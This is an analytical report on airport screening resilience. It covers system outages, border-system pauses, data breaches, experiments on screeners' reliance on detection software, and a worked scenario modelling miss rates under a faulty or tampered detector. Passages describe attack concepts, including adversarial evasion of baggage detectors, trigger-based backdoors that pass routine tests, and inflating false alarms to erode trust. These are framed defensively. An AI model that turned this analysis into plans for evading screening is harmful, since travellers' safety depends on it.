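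Collins's MUSE software handles check-in and does not examine bags, and none of these accounts mentions a lapse in screening, but a similar attack could affect scanners. According to RTX, MUSE ran on each customer's own network. Several airports lost it at the same time, which suggests that the attacker had a common route into those networks, such as the supplier's remote access or its updates. RTX's notice does not identify the route. A manufacturer that maintains scanners remotely at many airports could create the same exposure, and an intruder might prefer to change the scanners' software without being noticed.

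### Outages without an attacker

Some of the largest outages were accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Many of them crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them one by one. Most airlines recovered quickly, but Delta Air Lines did not return to normal until 25 July. By then it had cancelled more than 7,000 flights and disrupted the journeys of over 1.3 million people.

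CrowdStrike's product was meant to protect Windows computers from attack. Some screening machines also run Windows, and a faulty update to a security program installed on all of them could disable them all at once. An operator can reduce this risk by installing each update on a few machines first, although this delays the update for the rest.

A more recent case involved air traffic rather than screening. In November 2026, an FAA outage halted flights across the United States. According to Kovacs (2026) in *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop*, officials found no evidence of hacking, and the FBI was reportedly looking into a software update.

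The UK's border gates have failed several times. At 7.44 pm on 7 May 2024, the Home Office lost network connectivity, and both the gates and the officers' desks stopped working at every port until just after midnight. Six days later, a minister explained the cause to the House of Lords more openly than the Home Office's general policy would suggest. The minister said that equipment directing network traffic in the data centres had a capacity problem, which had built up through a series of changes to modernise the network, according to Parallel Parliament's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage* (2024).

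During the outage, officers used laptops that did not need the network and checked passengers against the Warnings Index, a border watchlist. Computer Weekly's *Cyber attack ruled out as source of UK Border Force outage* reports that passengers at many airports queued for over an hour. The Home Office said that it had activated its contingency plan within six minutes, that it saw no sign of malicious activity, and that "at no point was border security compromised".

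Outsiders cannot check the last of these claims. If the laptops held a stored copy of the watchlist, it may have lacked the newest names. Officers also had to compare faces by eye, which is a weak defence against morphed photos. Still, having every traveller meet an officer with a watchlist was a far better fallback than opening the barrier.

The causes of the earlier failures are less certain. According to The Press and Journal, Dan Jarvis, then an opposition spokesman, told the House of Commons that a failed upgrade had caused the May 2023 failure and that the gates had failed three times in two months in 2021. The Home Office has not confirmed the cause of the 2023 failure, though the minister said the 2024 outage was unrelated to any previous incident.

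A fault and an attack can look the same to passengers, but they require different repairs. Engineers can usually restore service after a fault once they have fixed the cause, but after an attack they also need to confirm that the intruder has gone and left nothing altered. This probably explains part of why the UK's gates took four hours to restore and Berlin's check-in system took 16 days. After an attack on a scanner, the airport would also need to check the scanner's detection model and alarm threshold before reopening the lane, because a scanner that starts up normally may still miss threats.

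People who only want to disrupt flights can do so without hacking a computer. Hoax bomb threats affected more than 25 flights across Europe within days in November 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bomb hoaxes, rogue drones and cyberattacks expose cracks in Europe’s aviation security* (2026).

### When a border system is too slow

The EU's Entry/Exit System has had a more gradual availability problem. The system replaces passport stamps with biometric records for travellers from outside the EU, and it became fully operational on 10 April 2026. eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* reports that Romanian authorities used it to discover a person travelling under two identities, whom border officers had already turned away several times.

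Collecting biometrics has also lengthened the average check from 20 seconds to 90, according to Corry (2026) in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*. In February, before the full launch, Hughes (2026) reported in Euronews that airline groups blamed "chronic border control understaffing" and "unresolved technology issues". Neither problem is an attack, and understaffing is not a computer fault.

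EU law allowed countries to suspend parts of the EES for 90 days after its full launch, and possibly for another 60 days to cover the summer (International Airport Review, 2026). Border authorities used this freedom, and by August some were switching the system off when too many travellers arrived at once, and so took no biometrics from them (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*).

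Airports and airlines wanted more freedom to suspend the EU's Entry/Exit System, but the European Commission refused. According to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*, the Commission argued that only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were in difficulty, and that gaps in the records could make it impossible to calculate how long a visitor may stay. The second argument is stronger, because crossing points range from quiet road posts to major airports, and the 20 in difficulty could account for a large share of travellers.

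The right to suspend checks was due to end on 6 September, although nine countries had asked for more flexibility, according to The Connexion's *Is the EU set to relax September’s strict EES implementation?*. Corry reported queues of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris on the first day of full enforcement. The consumer group Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* later listed nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, that had reportedly delayed the full rollout and might keep suspending checks. The travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in early December, according to Cudahy's *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (2026).

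These pauses weaken security as well as record-keeping. The system can expose a morphed passport only if it holds biometrics from the first person who used the passport, and these may not be collected during a pause. An attacker who slowed the system down might also cause a pause deliberately, so an attack on availability could open a gap in identity checks. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

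### What data thieves took

In June 2019, CBP disclosed that hackers had stolen pictures of travellers and number plates from a subcontractor, which had copied them from CBP's systems to its own network against the agency's rules. The DHS inspector general later found that the stolen pictures included about 184,000 images of travellers from a face recognition trial, at least 19 of which had appeared on the dark web. CBP did not know that the subcontractor had the copies, so it could not protect them.

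The breach at Manchester Airports Group in August 2026 involved many more people but less sensitive data. The company runs Manchester, London Stansted and East Midlands airports. On 25 August, a few days after the first access, it learned that an intruder had reached records on about 8.7 million customers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on Manchester Airports Group exposes data of 8.7 million customers*). The records came from bookings for parking, lounges and Fast Track security lanes, and from airport Wi-Fi sign-ups. The vast majority contained only an email address. Others included phone numbers, postcodes and vehicle registrations.

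The company refused to pay a ransom, according to IBTimes UK's *Three UK Airports Hit by Cyberattack* (2026). TechRadar's *Manchester Airports hackers post data of 8.7m people after failed extortion* reported on 2 September that a group called FulcrumSec then posted the data online. The company said the breach had not affected aviation security. That is plausible, since a database of parking customers does not need to be connected to a scanner, but the company did not disclose how the intruder got in.

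### Could stolen data help someone pass screening?

The FlyCASS researchers could add a name to a live list, whereas the Manchester hackers obtained a copy of customers' details. Having the copy does not let them alter a scan, a passenger's screening status or the photograph on a passport chip. A Fast Track booking would not help them avoid screening either, because Fast Track passengers go through the same screening after a shorter queue.

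The stolen details could indirectly help an attacker get into more important systems. Some of the customers probably work at the airports or for their suppliers, and a message that mentions a real parking booking is more convincing than a generic one. If such a message led an employee to give away a password, the attacker might use it to get into one of those systems, but would still need to take several more steps to reach a scanner or a crew list.

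The theft of border photographs harms travellers' privacy much more clearly than it endangers the border. It is a longer-lasting problem than the theft of passwords because people cannot change their faces. But an impostor would gain little from the photographs, since most people's pictures are easy to get elsewhere. The impostor would also need the traveller's passport and a disguise or image that gets past the gate's checks.

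A stolen detection model would be far more useful to an attacker. In the X-Adv experiments, attacks built with full access to a baggage detector were more effective than attacks built on substitute models. An intruder who copied a scanner's software could also study it at leisure, as the university team did with its second-hand body scanner. No such theft from a scanner manufacturer appears to have been made public, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. Data protection laws can oblige a company to tell people that it has lost their personal data, but a manufacturer that lost a detection model, which is a trade secret, might have no duty to tell the public.

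## Studies of screeners working with automated detection

If an attacker makes a baggage detector miss a weapon, a screener who looks at the image may still notice it. Experiments with professional screeners suggest that whether they do depends mainly on how recognisable the item is. In two experiments, screeners caught most of the bombs that the software missed, but in another they missed most of these bombs too. The experiments simulated ordinary errors rather than attacks, so they provide only indirect evidence about a compromised detector.

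Much of this research comes from CASRA and a Swiss university that works with it. It mostly concerns software that draws a red frame around anything in a cabin bag that might be an explosive. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the framed area and decides whether to clear the bag. Under automated decision, every flagged bag is searched. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both procedures with unaided screening, using screeners from two international airports. It concluded that wide use of the software would increase explosives detection and that regulators should consider automated decision.

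### When the software misses a bomb

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 98. Each judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a simulated bomb. One group viewed easier images without detection software, a second viewed easier images with it, and a third viewed harder images with it. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs (75%) and had a false alarm rate of 9%.

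| Result for screeners with the software | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Flagged bombs that screeners cleared | 42% | 54% |
| All bombs caught (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 39% |
| Bombs flagged by the software | 75% | 75% |

On the easier images, screeners with the software caught more bombs than the unaided group. But both groups with the software would have caught more if they had sent every flagged bag to a search and treated unflagged bags as before. Detection would then have risen to about 85% on the easier images and 80% on the harder ones, assuming the searches found every bomb.

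Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses in the first row to over-reliance, in which people accept the software's result instead of checking for themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much of the problem over-reliance explains. Screeners may have missed the unflagged bombs because they were hard to see. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to show the same bombs to people with and without the software, but the unaided group never saw the harder images, and the paper reports that group's results for all the bombs together. Only four bombs were unflagged, so one unusually difficult image could have changed the result considerably.

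Screeners still examined the images of unflagged bags themselves. On the harder images, they rejected 18% of the unflagged bags that held bombs, compared with only 3% of those that held nothing prohibited. Their answers to a questionnaire about trust did not predict how closely they followed the software, so a staff survey would be a poor way for an airport to detect over-reliance.

### Why another experiment had a better result

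Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, found much higher detection rates with software that was about as accurate. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners they tested. The software flagged 48 of 64 bombs, again 75%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Screeners caught 90% to 93% of all the bombs, depending on the group.

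These figures give a minimum for the bombs that the software missed. If screeners caught a share a of the flagged bombs and a share u of the unflagged ones, their overall detection rate was

H = 0.75a + 0.25u

Since a cannot exceed 1, u must be at least (H − 0.75)/0.25, which is 60% for the lowest group and 72% for the highest. The 2022 experiment found 40% on easier images and 18% on harder ones.

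The difference is most likely because trained screeners could recognise the bombs' components in the 2025 study, whereas in the 2022 study much of what screeners had learned to look for was hard to see. Bombs were also more common in the 2025 study, at 12% of images compared with 4%, which may have kept screeners more alert.

An earlier experiment, reported in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), came closer to simulating a badly damaged detector. One version of the software flagged only 21% of explosive threats, yet screeners using it caught at least 79% of the recognisable bombs. By the same kind of calculation, the screeners found at least 73% of the recognisable bombs that the software missed. They did much worse with explosive threats that were harder to recognise.

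A screener is therefore a useful backstop against an attack that hides a recognisable weapon from the software, as X-Adv did with knives and scissors. Screeners are less useful if the attacker also picks an item that people find hard to recognise. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, the researchers told screeners the software's error rates and let them practise with it. After an attack, screeners would not know that the detector had become worse, and they might take a long time to adjust.

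Those experiments all used explosives detection. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of software that highlights guns and knives. The study examines, among other things, whether screeners do worse when the software misses a threat, a comparison the 2022 experiment lacked. CASRA had not finished analysing the data when it announced the study in June 2025.

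### Why most alarms are false

Screeners also cleared many bombs that the software had flagged. One reason is that they see so many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them hold a prohibited item. With 90% detection and a 10% false alarm rate, the results are:

| | Bags with a prohibited item | Harmless bags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 9,999 | 10,008 |
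| Not flagged | 1 | 89,991 | 89,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 10,008 alarms are correct, or about one in 1,100. A screener who cleared every flagged bag without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but would let all nine items through.

Threat image projection makes alarms more credible. CASRA estimates that projection and covert tests together raise the share of images with a real or simulated explosive to between 1% and 2%. At that share, between 8% and 16% of the software's alarms would be correct if it flagged simulated threats as reliably as real ones.

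The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. CASRA's 2021 newsletter summarises an experiment that measured it with three versions of the detection software.

| Version | Explosive threats flagged | False alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
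| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, and CASRA takes this as evidence that people follow alarms more when the alarms are more often right. The match is limited evidence of this, because screeners who judged every alarm perfectly would also act on exactly the share that was correct. The share of true alarms that screeners dismissed is a better measure. With the typical version, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on hard-to-recognise threats, though some of those mistakes probably came from the difficulty of the images rather than from distrust.

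Letting screeners clear alarms also avoids unnecessary searches. In the 2022 experiment, screeners sent only 8% to 13% of falsely flagged bags for a search, which kept the number of searches manageable. They were better than chance at telling true alarms from false ones, but not good enough to clear explosives alarms safely by eye.

### How extra false alarms can help an attacker

An attacker who only raises the false alarm rate can still weaken security, even if the software continues to flag every threat it flagged before. In the example above, a rise from 10% to 30% would mean almost 30,000 false alarms for the same nine true ones. If screeners had been acting on six of the nine and now acted on four, two more prohibited items would get through. (Those last two numbers are invented.)

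Automated decision removes the screener's chance to dismiss an alarm, but searching 30,000 bags instead of 10,000 would slow the checkpoint badly. CASRA considers searching 5% of bags feasible without more staff, but calls 20% impractical. Managers might respond by shortening the searches, going back to on-screen resolution or raising the alarm threshold. Any of these could increase the miss rate, and raising the threshold would do so while making the fault appear fixed.

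No one appears to have tested such an attack on a working checkpoint. The experiments compare different versions of the software, so they do not show how quickly screeners would lose confidence in it after a sudden change. A jump in alarms is visible, unlike a rise in misses. An airport that treats the jump as possible tampering and checks the software before changing the alarm threshold has a good chance of stopping the attack.

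A false alarm can also distract a screener from a real threat in the same image. In the 2025 experiment, some groups saw images in which the software framed a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Their detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the group whose false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller. Huegli and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Goh and others in which students missed most of the knives when the alarm pointed to the wrong place. Professional training and colour images probably helped the screeners in 2025.

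Searching every flagged bag would solve much of this problem, because an officer would open the bag even if the alarm marked the wrong place. The officer would need to search the whole bag, though, not only the marked object.

### Why people miss rare threats

Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, even when they work without software. Wolfe and colleagues studied this in 2013 with newly trained airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of images. Prohibited items were rare in every set but the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, where threats were rare again.

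Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute the effect to a shift in how people respond. Screeners who rarely see a threat need stronger evidence before they reject a bag. Suppose the level of suspicion an image produces follows a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless bags and on 2 for bags with a threat, both with a standard deviation of 1. A screener who rejects every bag above 1 catches 84% of threats and wrongly rejects 16% of harmless bags. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts wrong rejections to about 2% but also cuts detection to 50%, even though the screener can still tell threats from harmless bags as well as before.

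Good software makes this worse for unflagged images, where a human check matters most. In the base-rate example, only one of the 89,992 unflagged bags holds a prohibited item. A screener could look at unflagged images for years without finding a real threat. If an attacker then disabled detection, all 10 prohibited items might be among the unflagged bags, but they would still be extremely rare.

Threat image projection counters the effect by inserting artificial threats, which raises the share of images with a threat to between 2% and 4%. To prepare screeners for a compromised detector, an airport would need to show some of these artificial threats without an alarm frame. If every one had a frame, screeners could learn to check only flagged areas.

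Huegli and colleagues acknowledge that threats were more common in their experiments than at an airport. Real screeners may therefore do worse than the figures above suggest, especially with unflagged items.

### What covert tests have found

Covert tests avoid some of the artificial conditions of an experiment, because officers do not know they are taking part. The DHS inspector general ran well-known tests in the United States in 2014, 2015 and 2017, but the detailed results are classified.

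Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, gave Congress an official account of the 2014 checked baggage tests and the 2015 checkpoint tests. The 2014 tests found significant weaknesses caused by both people and technology. TSA had invested more than $550 million since a 2009 report on the same subject, but screening had not improved. In the 2015 tests, auditors with no special training visited eight airports of different sizes. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across the airports. He blamed technology, procedures and human error, but gave no failure rate.

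Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reported that the 2017 tests found problems with equipment and with how officers did their jobs. It also described the 2015 failure rates with body scanners as "extremely high". International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* reported a 2017 failure rate of around 80%, a leaked figure from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC News. Without the number of tests and the definition of a failure, this figure is too uncertain to use as a checkpoint's miss rate.

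The inspector general later ran another classified covert audit, which led to an urgent letter to the head of DHS on 26 August 2025, according to a statement by Senator Duckworth on Capitol Releases. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that investigators questioned whether a 2025 change in screening policy had gone further than the technology allowed. DHS disputes the criticism, according to IBTimes UK. In April 2026, Duckworth called on TSA to reverse the policy. No failure rate from this audit appears to be public, and the dispute concerns the limits of equipment that has not been tampered with, not a cyberattack.

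### Why a failed test does not identify the cause

A covert test usually records whether the item got through. Suppose the software flags a share s of test items, screeners and searchers correctly handle a share h of those alarms, and nobody checks unflagged bags. The share of items that get through is

1 − s·h

If the software flags 90% of prohibited items and staff handle 60% of those alarms correctly, 46% of the items get through. The same share gets through if the software flags 60% and staff handle 90% of the alarms correctly. An airport with the first problem needs to change its training or procedures, while one with the second needs to examine its machines. A tampered detector could cause the second problem, and a test that recorded only how many items got through would not show that the detector was at fault.

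To find out why a test item was missed, investigators need to save the scan, the software's output and the screener's decision for each test. They can then run the scan through a trusted copy of the software. If the trusted copy flags the item and the installed one did not, someone may have altered the machine or its settings. If both miss it, the problem may be in the approved model or in the scan itself.

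According to Roth, TSA had no process in 2014 for finding the cause when equipment failed a covert test. It also could not independently check whether installed explosives detectors met the required standard. GAO (2019) reported that TSA had found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015 and had since taken steps to improve, but had made only "limited efforts" to analyse the results.

Threat image projection can help to separate screeners' performance from that of the machines. Many airports use it to measure how well their screeners detect threats, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). If an airport's covert test results got worse while its screeners' scores on artificial threats stayed the same, investigators would have a reason to check the machines.

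### Full viewing, alarm-only viewing and remote review

Checkpoint staff usually assess every image, according to Smiths Detection's *Airport weapon detection*. This gives them a chance to catch whatever the software misses, including misses caused by an attack. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 images, using an expert's later judgement as the reference. Of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected, the model wrongly cleared 339 and the inspectors 840. The inspectors had correctly rejected all 339 images that the model missed, but nobody would have looked at those images if staff viewed only the ones that triggered an alarm.

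That comparison may overstate how well the combination performs. It includes no prohibited items that both the model and the inspectors missed. If their mistakes were independent, one would expect about 38 such items, so the expert probably overlooked some. The inspectors also made their decisions without seeing the model's alarms, which might have changed those decisions.

The main arguments for alarm-only viewing concern cost and attention. Smiths Detection, which sells the software, points out that algorithms do not get tired or distracted, whereas EU rules require screeners to take at least a 10-minute break after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing. In the base-rate example, staff would look at about 10,000 images instead of 100,000. If they normally spent 10 seconds per image, they could spend 30 seconds on each flagged one and still use less than a third of the time. Threats would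 also be nine times as common among the images they saw, though still very rare.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) reports an experiment in which 51 hold baggage screeners looked for bombs in 256 images, half of which contained one. Screeners who could rotate and slice a three-dimensional CT image detected bombs better than those with two fixed views, particularly in cluttered bags, and without significantly more false alarms. This is good evidence for giving screeners CT images of flagged bags, though doing so would not help them find bombs in bags that the software clears.

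Alarm-only viewing is reasonable if the software is more accurate than the screeners and the airport can show that nobody has altered it, though the second condition is harder to meet. Having screeners also view a random 5% of unflagged images would catch few individual threats. If an attack left all 10 prohibited items in the example unflagged, the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one, and the screener would still have to recognise it. Regular tests with known threats would reveal a disabled detector much sooner.

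An airport can combine remote review with either procedure, because it changes where people work but not which images they see. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 32* (2024) gives two reasons for it: staff work in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and managers can assign them more flexibly. If images from many lanes go to whichever reviewer is free, a corrupt screener also has less chance of clearing an accomplice's bag.

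CASRA used threat image projection results to compare remote and local screeners, which is a sensible way to measure human performance. That method might not reveal a problem in the network, because an attacker could alter real images and leave the artificial ones unchanged. Sending physical test items through the scanner and following their images to the reviewer's screen would test the whole route.

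For checkpoints, Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag the software flags while screeners continue to inspect all images for threats it has missed. This takes more screener time than viewing only the flagged images, but it uses the software where it outperformed people in the 2022 experiment and keeps a human check on bags that a compromised detector would clear.

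## A worked airport scenario: from a faulty detector to an unscreened item

A mid-sized airport has five CT lanes, all running the same automated threat detection software. One morning the software loses its ability to recognise one type of threat. The cause could be an attack or a bad update, and the calculation is the same for both. The machines still run and flag harmless bags at the usual rate, so nothing looks wrong. The airport and its figures are invented, except for the lane speed of 170 bags an hour, which is the average DHS OIG reported for TSA's first checkpoint CT scanners.

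### How much gets through

When the software works, it catches 90% of this type of threat. Screeners look at every image and catch 30% of what the software misses, and officers search 5% of bags at random. Assume that officers also search every flagged bag and that a search always finds the threat. Both assumptions flatter the airport, since screeners in experiments cleared many true alarms. A threat then reaches the sterile area only if the software, the screener and the random search all fail:

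0.10 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.0665, or 6.65%

If the software cannot detect the item, the first factor rises from 0.10 to 1 and the miss rate becomes 66.5%. If screeners have also come to rely on the software and catch only 10% of what it misses, the miss rate is 85.5%. Under alarm-only viewing, nobody looks at an unflagged image, so the screener's factor becomes 1.

| Procedure | Miss rate, software working | Miss rate, software blind |
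|---|---|---|
| Screeners view every image and catch 30% of what the software misses | 6.65% | 66.5% |
| Screeners view every image but catch only 10% | 8.55% | 85.5% |
| Alarm-only viewing | 9.5% | 95% |

Having screeners view only the images that the software flags saves staff time and adds less than 3 percentage points to the miss rate on an ordinary day, but it adds 28.5 points while the software cannot detect threats. An airport that judges alarm-only viewing by its everyday results may consider the extra misses acceptable, and it will underrate what the screeners contribute.

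### Layers that fail together

The multiplication is exact only if each layer's performance is measured on the bags that got past the layers before it. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the results is easier, but it works only if the layers fail independently. They often don't, because an item that is hard for the software to recognise tends to be hard for a person too.

For example, say half of all threats are easy and half are hard. The software misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and screeners working alone miss 10% and 90%. Overall, the software misses 10% and the screeners 50%, so multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 5% getting past both. The true figure is 8.2%, the average of 0.02 × 0.10 and 0.18 × 0.90.

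The same example shows why the screeners' 30% catch rate may change once the software stops detecting threats. The threats that working software misses are nearly all hard, and the screeners in the example catch only 18% of them. If the software detected nothing, the screeners would face the easy threats as well and would catch 50% of the total. Over-reliance on the software lowers the catch rate, however, so the rate could rise or fall.

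A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several layers at once. If a fault in the CT reconstruction removed the threat from the image, the software and the screener would both miss it. Only the random search could still catch it, so the miss rate would be 95% no matter how many people looked at the screen.

If the fault affected only one of the five lanes and passengers were spread evenly, the average miss rate would be 18.6%. Because all five run the same software, one bad update raises it to 66.5%. TSA's July 2020 upgrade of its checkpoint CT scanners carried the same risk.

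Much simpler equipment has failed for the same reason. CBS News reported that over eight days in early 2002, staff at five US airports discovered that metal detectors had come unplugged. They noticed only after passengers had walked through, and the airports had to empty terminals and screen people again. The government's remedy included brackets to hold the plugs in place.

### How long the fault could last

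A realistic test item is the quickest way to expose a general loss of detection. Staff at the invented airport send one through each lane every morning. Working software misses 10% of these items, so a single miss proves little, and the airport investigates a lane after two misses in a row. If the software misses a share q of the test items, the average number of tests before that happens is

(1 + q)/q²

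If the software is blind, it misses every test item (q = 1), and an investigation starts after two mornings. If the fault has only lowered detection from 90% to 60%, an investigation takes about nine mornings on average. Healthy software triggers an investigation about once every 110 tests, so an airport with five lanes would investigate a healthy machine about every 22 days. The airport could avoid these false alarms by using an easy test item that healthy software always flags, but damaged software might flag it too.

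Without such tests, the fault could last for months. GAO noted that TSA's policy lets staff complete periodic technology reviews by non-technical means, such as reviewing contracts or acquisition documents. Those reviews would not reveal that the software was missing this type of threat. If one person a day tries to bring in such an item, the faulty software would let through about 1.3 items in two days and about 120 in six months. Working software would let through about 12 in six months.

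A fault that appears only when a trigger is present passes every morning test, because the test item does not carry the trigger. The overall miss rate stays at 6.65% for everyone except the attacker, for whom it is 66.5%. Screeners and random searches would still catch the attacker's item about a third of the time. But the software normally misses one in ten such items, so its failure would look like an ordinary miss unless someone saved the scan and examined it with a different detector. If the fault was already in the approved version, it could last as long as the model stays in use.

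Even when testers find a problem, the people who need to know may not be told. After the DHS inspector general's covert checkpoint tests in 2025, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. CBS News reported that TSA's leaders were not among them. By March 2026, the inspector general had not received TSA's formal response, which was due within 90 days of the final report in November. The former head of DHS testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general said his office had seen no evidence of that.

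### When a lane closes

To examine a suspect machine, staff have to close its lane. The five lanes together can screen 850 bags an hour, and 800 arrive. Closing one cuts capacity to 680, so the queue grows by 120 bags an hour. After two hours, the queue reaches 240 bags, and the last passenger in line waits about 21 minutes.

Once the lane reopens, the checkpoint can screen only 50 more bags an hour than arrive, so it needs 4.8 hours to clear the backlog of 240 bags. A two-hour closure therefore causes nearly seven hours of queues. Faster lanes could prevent these queues. The Bavarian State Government reports that Nuremberg's six CT lanes can handle up to 1,400 passengers an hour, or 233 per lane. At that rate, with one bag per passenger, four lanes could handle 800 arrivals an hour, although a checkpoint does not sustain its stated maximum all day.

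A single closed lane would not make anyone suspect an attack. TSA required its first checkpoint CT scanners to be available at least 96% of the time, according to DHS OIG. If each of the five scanners just met that target and their faults were independent, at least one would be out of service 18% of the time. The chance of finding all five out of service at once would be about one in ten million. If they do stop together, staff should look for a shared cause, such as an update, a power failure or an attack.

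As the queue grows, staff will be more tempted to save time. Dropping the random searches would raise the miss rate from 6.65% to 7% with working software, an increase small enough to seem harmless. If screeners also hurried and caught only 10% of what the software missed, the rate would reach 9%. Letting through unscreened the 120 bags an hour that the four lanes cannot handle, 15% of the total, would raise the average miss rate to about 21%. Managers could reduce the temptation by deciding in advance which checks staff may never drop, and by agreeing with airlines to hold flights instead.

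Staff shortages create the same pressure even when every machine works. CBS News reported that more than 450 TSA officers had left by the sixth week of the 2026 funding lapse and that absences among screeners had risen.

A sixth lane would let the airport close one lane without a queue building up. TSA planned to spend $1.28 billion on up to 490 CT scanners, including ten years of maintenance, or about $2.6 million each. Cologne Bonn spent about €25 million on a redesigned checkpoint with 11 CT lanes, or about €2.3 million a lane, according to Future Travel Experience's *Cologne Bonn Airport enhances passenger experience with fully modernised CT security checkpoint* (2026). The TSA and Cologne Bonn totals cover different things.

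### What the safeguards achieve and cost

A spare lane helps during an outage, but it would run the same faulty software and miss the same threats. The airport could search more bags at random, add a second detector that also catches 90% of the threats, or restore an earlier version of the software that it has verified.

| Arrangement | Software working | Main software blind | Blind, with alarm-only viewing |
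|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 5% random searches | 6.65% | 66.5% | 95% |
| 20% random searches | 5.6% | 56% | 80% |
| Second independent detector | 0.67% | 6.65% | 9.5% |
| Rollback to a verified version | 6.65% | 66.5%, then 6.65% after the rollback | 95%, then 9.5% after the rollback |

Raising the random search rate from 5% to 20% adds 120 searches an hour. At three minutes each, these take six hours of work, so the checkpoint needs at least six more officers. The reduction in the miss rate is modest for the cost of those officers. But a random search does not depend on the image, so it still works after a reconstruction fault and against a hidden trigger.

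**Adding a second detector** achieves much more, because if one detector is blind, the checkpoint is no worse off than it was originally. The airport would have to pay for the software and the computers to run it, and would also get more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags, and their errors are independent, the two together flag 19%. Searching the extra 72 bags each hour would occupy nearly four officers.

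The benefit depends on the detectors being independent. If one attack in four disabled both, the average miss rate under attack would be about 22%, not 6.65%. Two products trained on the same dataset could share a backdoor. Even products from different companies, trained on different data, would share a fault if they read images from the same damaged reconstruction.

Rolling back to a verified version of the software helps only after someone discovers the fault, so it is of little use without regular tests. The airport has to keep the verified copy where an intruder cannot alter it, and test it with threat items after installing it. If reinstalling the software closed all five lanes for an hour, 800 bags would be waiting at the end, and the checkpoint would need 16 hours to clear them. Waiting until night would avoid the queue, but threat items could pass undetected all day unless officers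 searched bags by hand.

An old version may also lack features. TSA said its 2020 upgrade could detect smaller amounts of explosive and let passengers leave laptops and liquids in their bags. Undoing such an upgrade would mean asking passengers to take those items out again. If this slowed each of the invented airport's lanes by 10%, capacity would fall to 765 bags an hour and the queue would grow by 35 bags an hour until arrivals dropped.

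Daily test items and a verified copy are probably the best first purchases, because they cost little and limit how long a general fault can last. A second detector is easiest to justify under alarm-only viewing, where no screener would notice what the first one missed.

### After someone finds the gap

Three hours into the fault, an officer finds a threat during a random search, and a check shows that detection has failed in all five lanes. About 2,400 bags have already gone through. Another 200 go through every 15 minutes, so it matters how quickly staff report the fault.

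In the United States, TSA staff have to report a breach to the agency's operations centre and record it in an incident database. DHS OIG's *Transportation Security Administration's Efforts To Identify and Track Security Breaches* (2012) explains that the centre looks for events at different airports that could be part of one coordinated attempt, a pattern that an attack on shared software might produce. The auditors checked files from six airports and found that only 42% of the breaches in them had been recorded in the database. If three airports each had one suspicious miss with a 42% chance of being recorded, the database would contain two or more of them only 38% of the time. TSA's reporting may well have improved since 2012.

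Local reporting can be slow too. In 2018, a woman walked into the secure area at Munich Airport without being screened. A guard noticed, but staff took about 15 minutes to tell a superior. The superior's report went to the district government, which told the federal police, according to DW's *Munich Airport chaos cost €1 million* (2018). By the time police cleared the terminal, she had boarded her plane. At New York's JFK in 2017, TSA took two hours to tell the airport's police about a lapse it should have reported at once, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Security Breach at JFK Airport Lets Nearly a Dozen Passengers Go Unscreened*.

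### Whether to empty the terminal

TSA's policy is to empty the terminal and screen everyone again, which happens several times a year, according to Axios' *TSA protocols create security risks, experts say* (2023). EU law is less specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), if unscreened people have entered the most sensitive areas, staff must search as soon as possible the parts that "could have been contaminated". Passengers checked by software that could not detect a particular threat were still formally screened. A sensible authority would treat them as unscreened for that threat, but the regulation does not explicitly require this.

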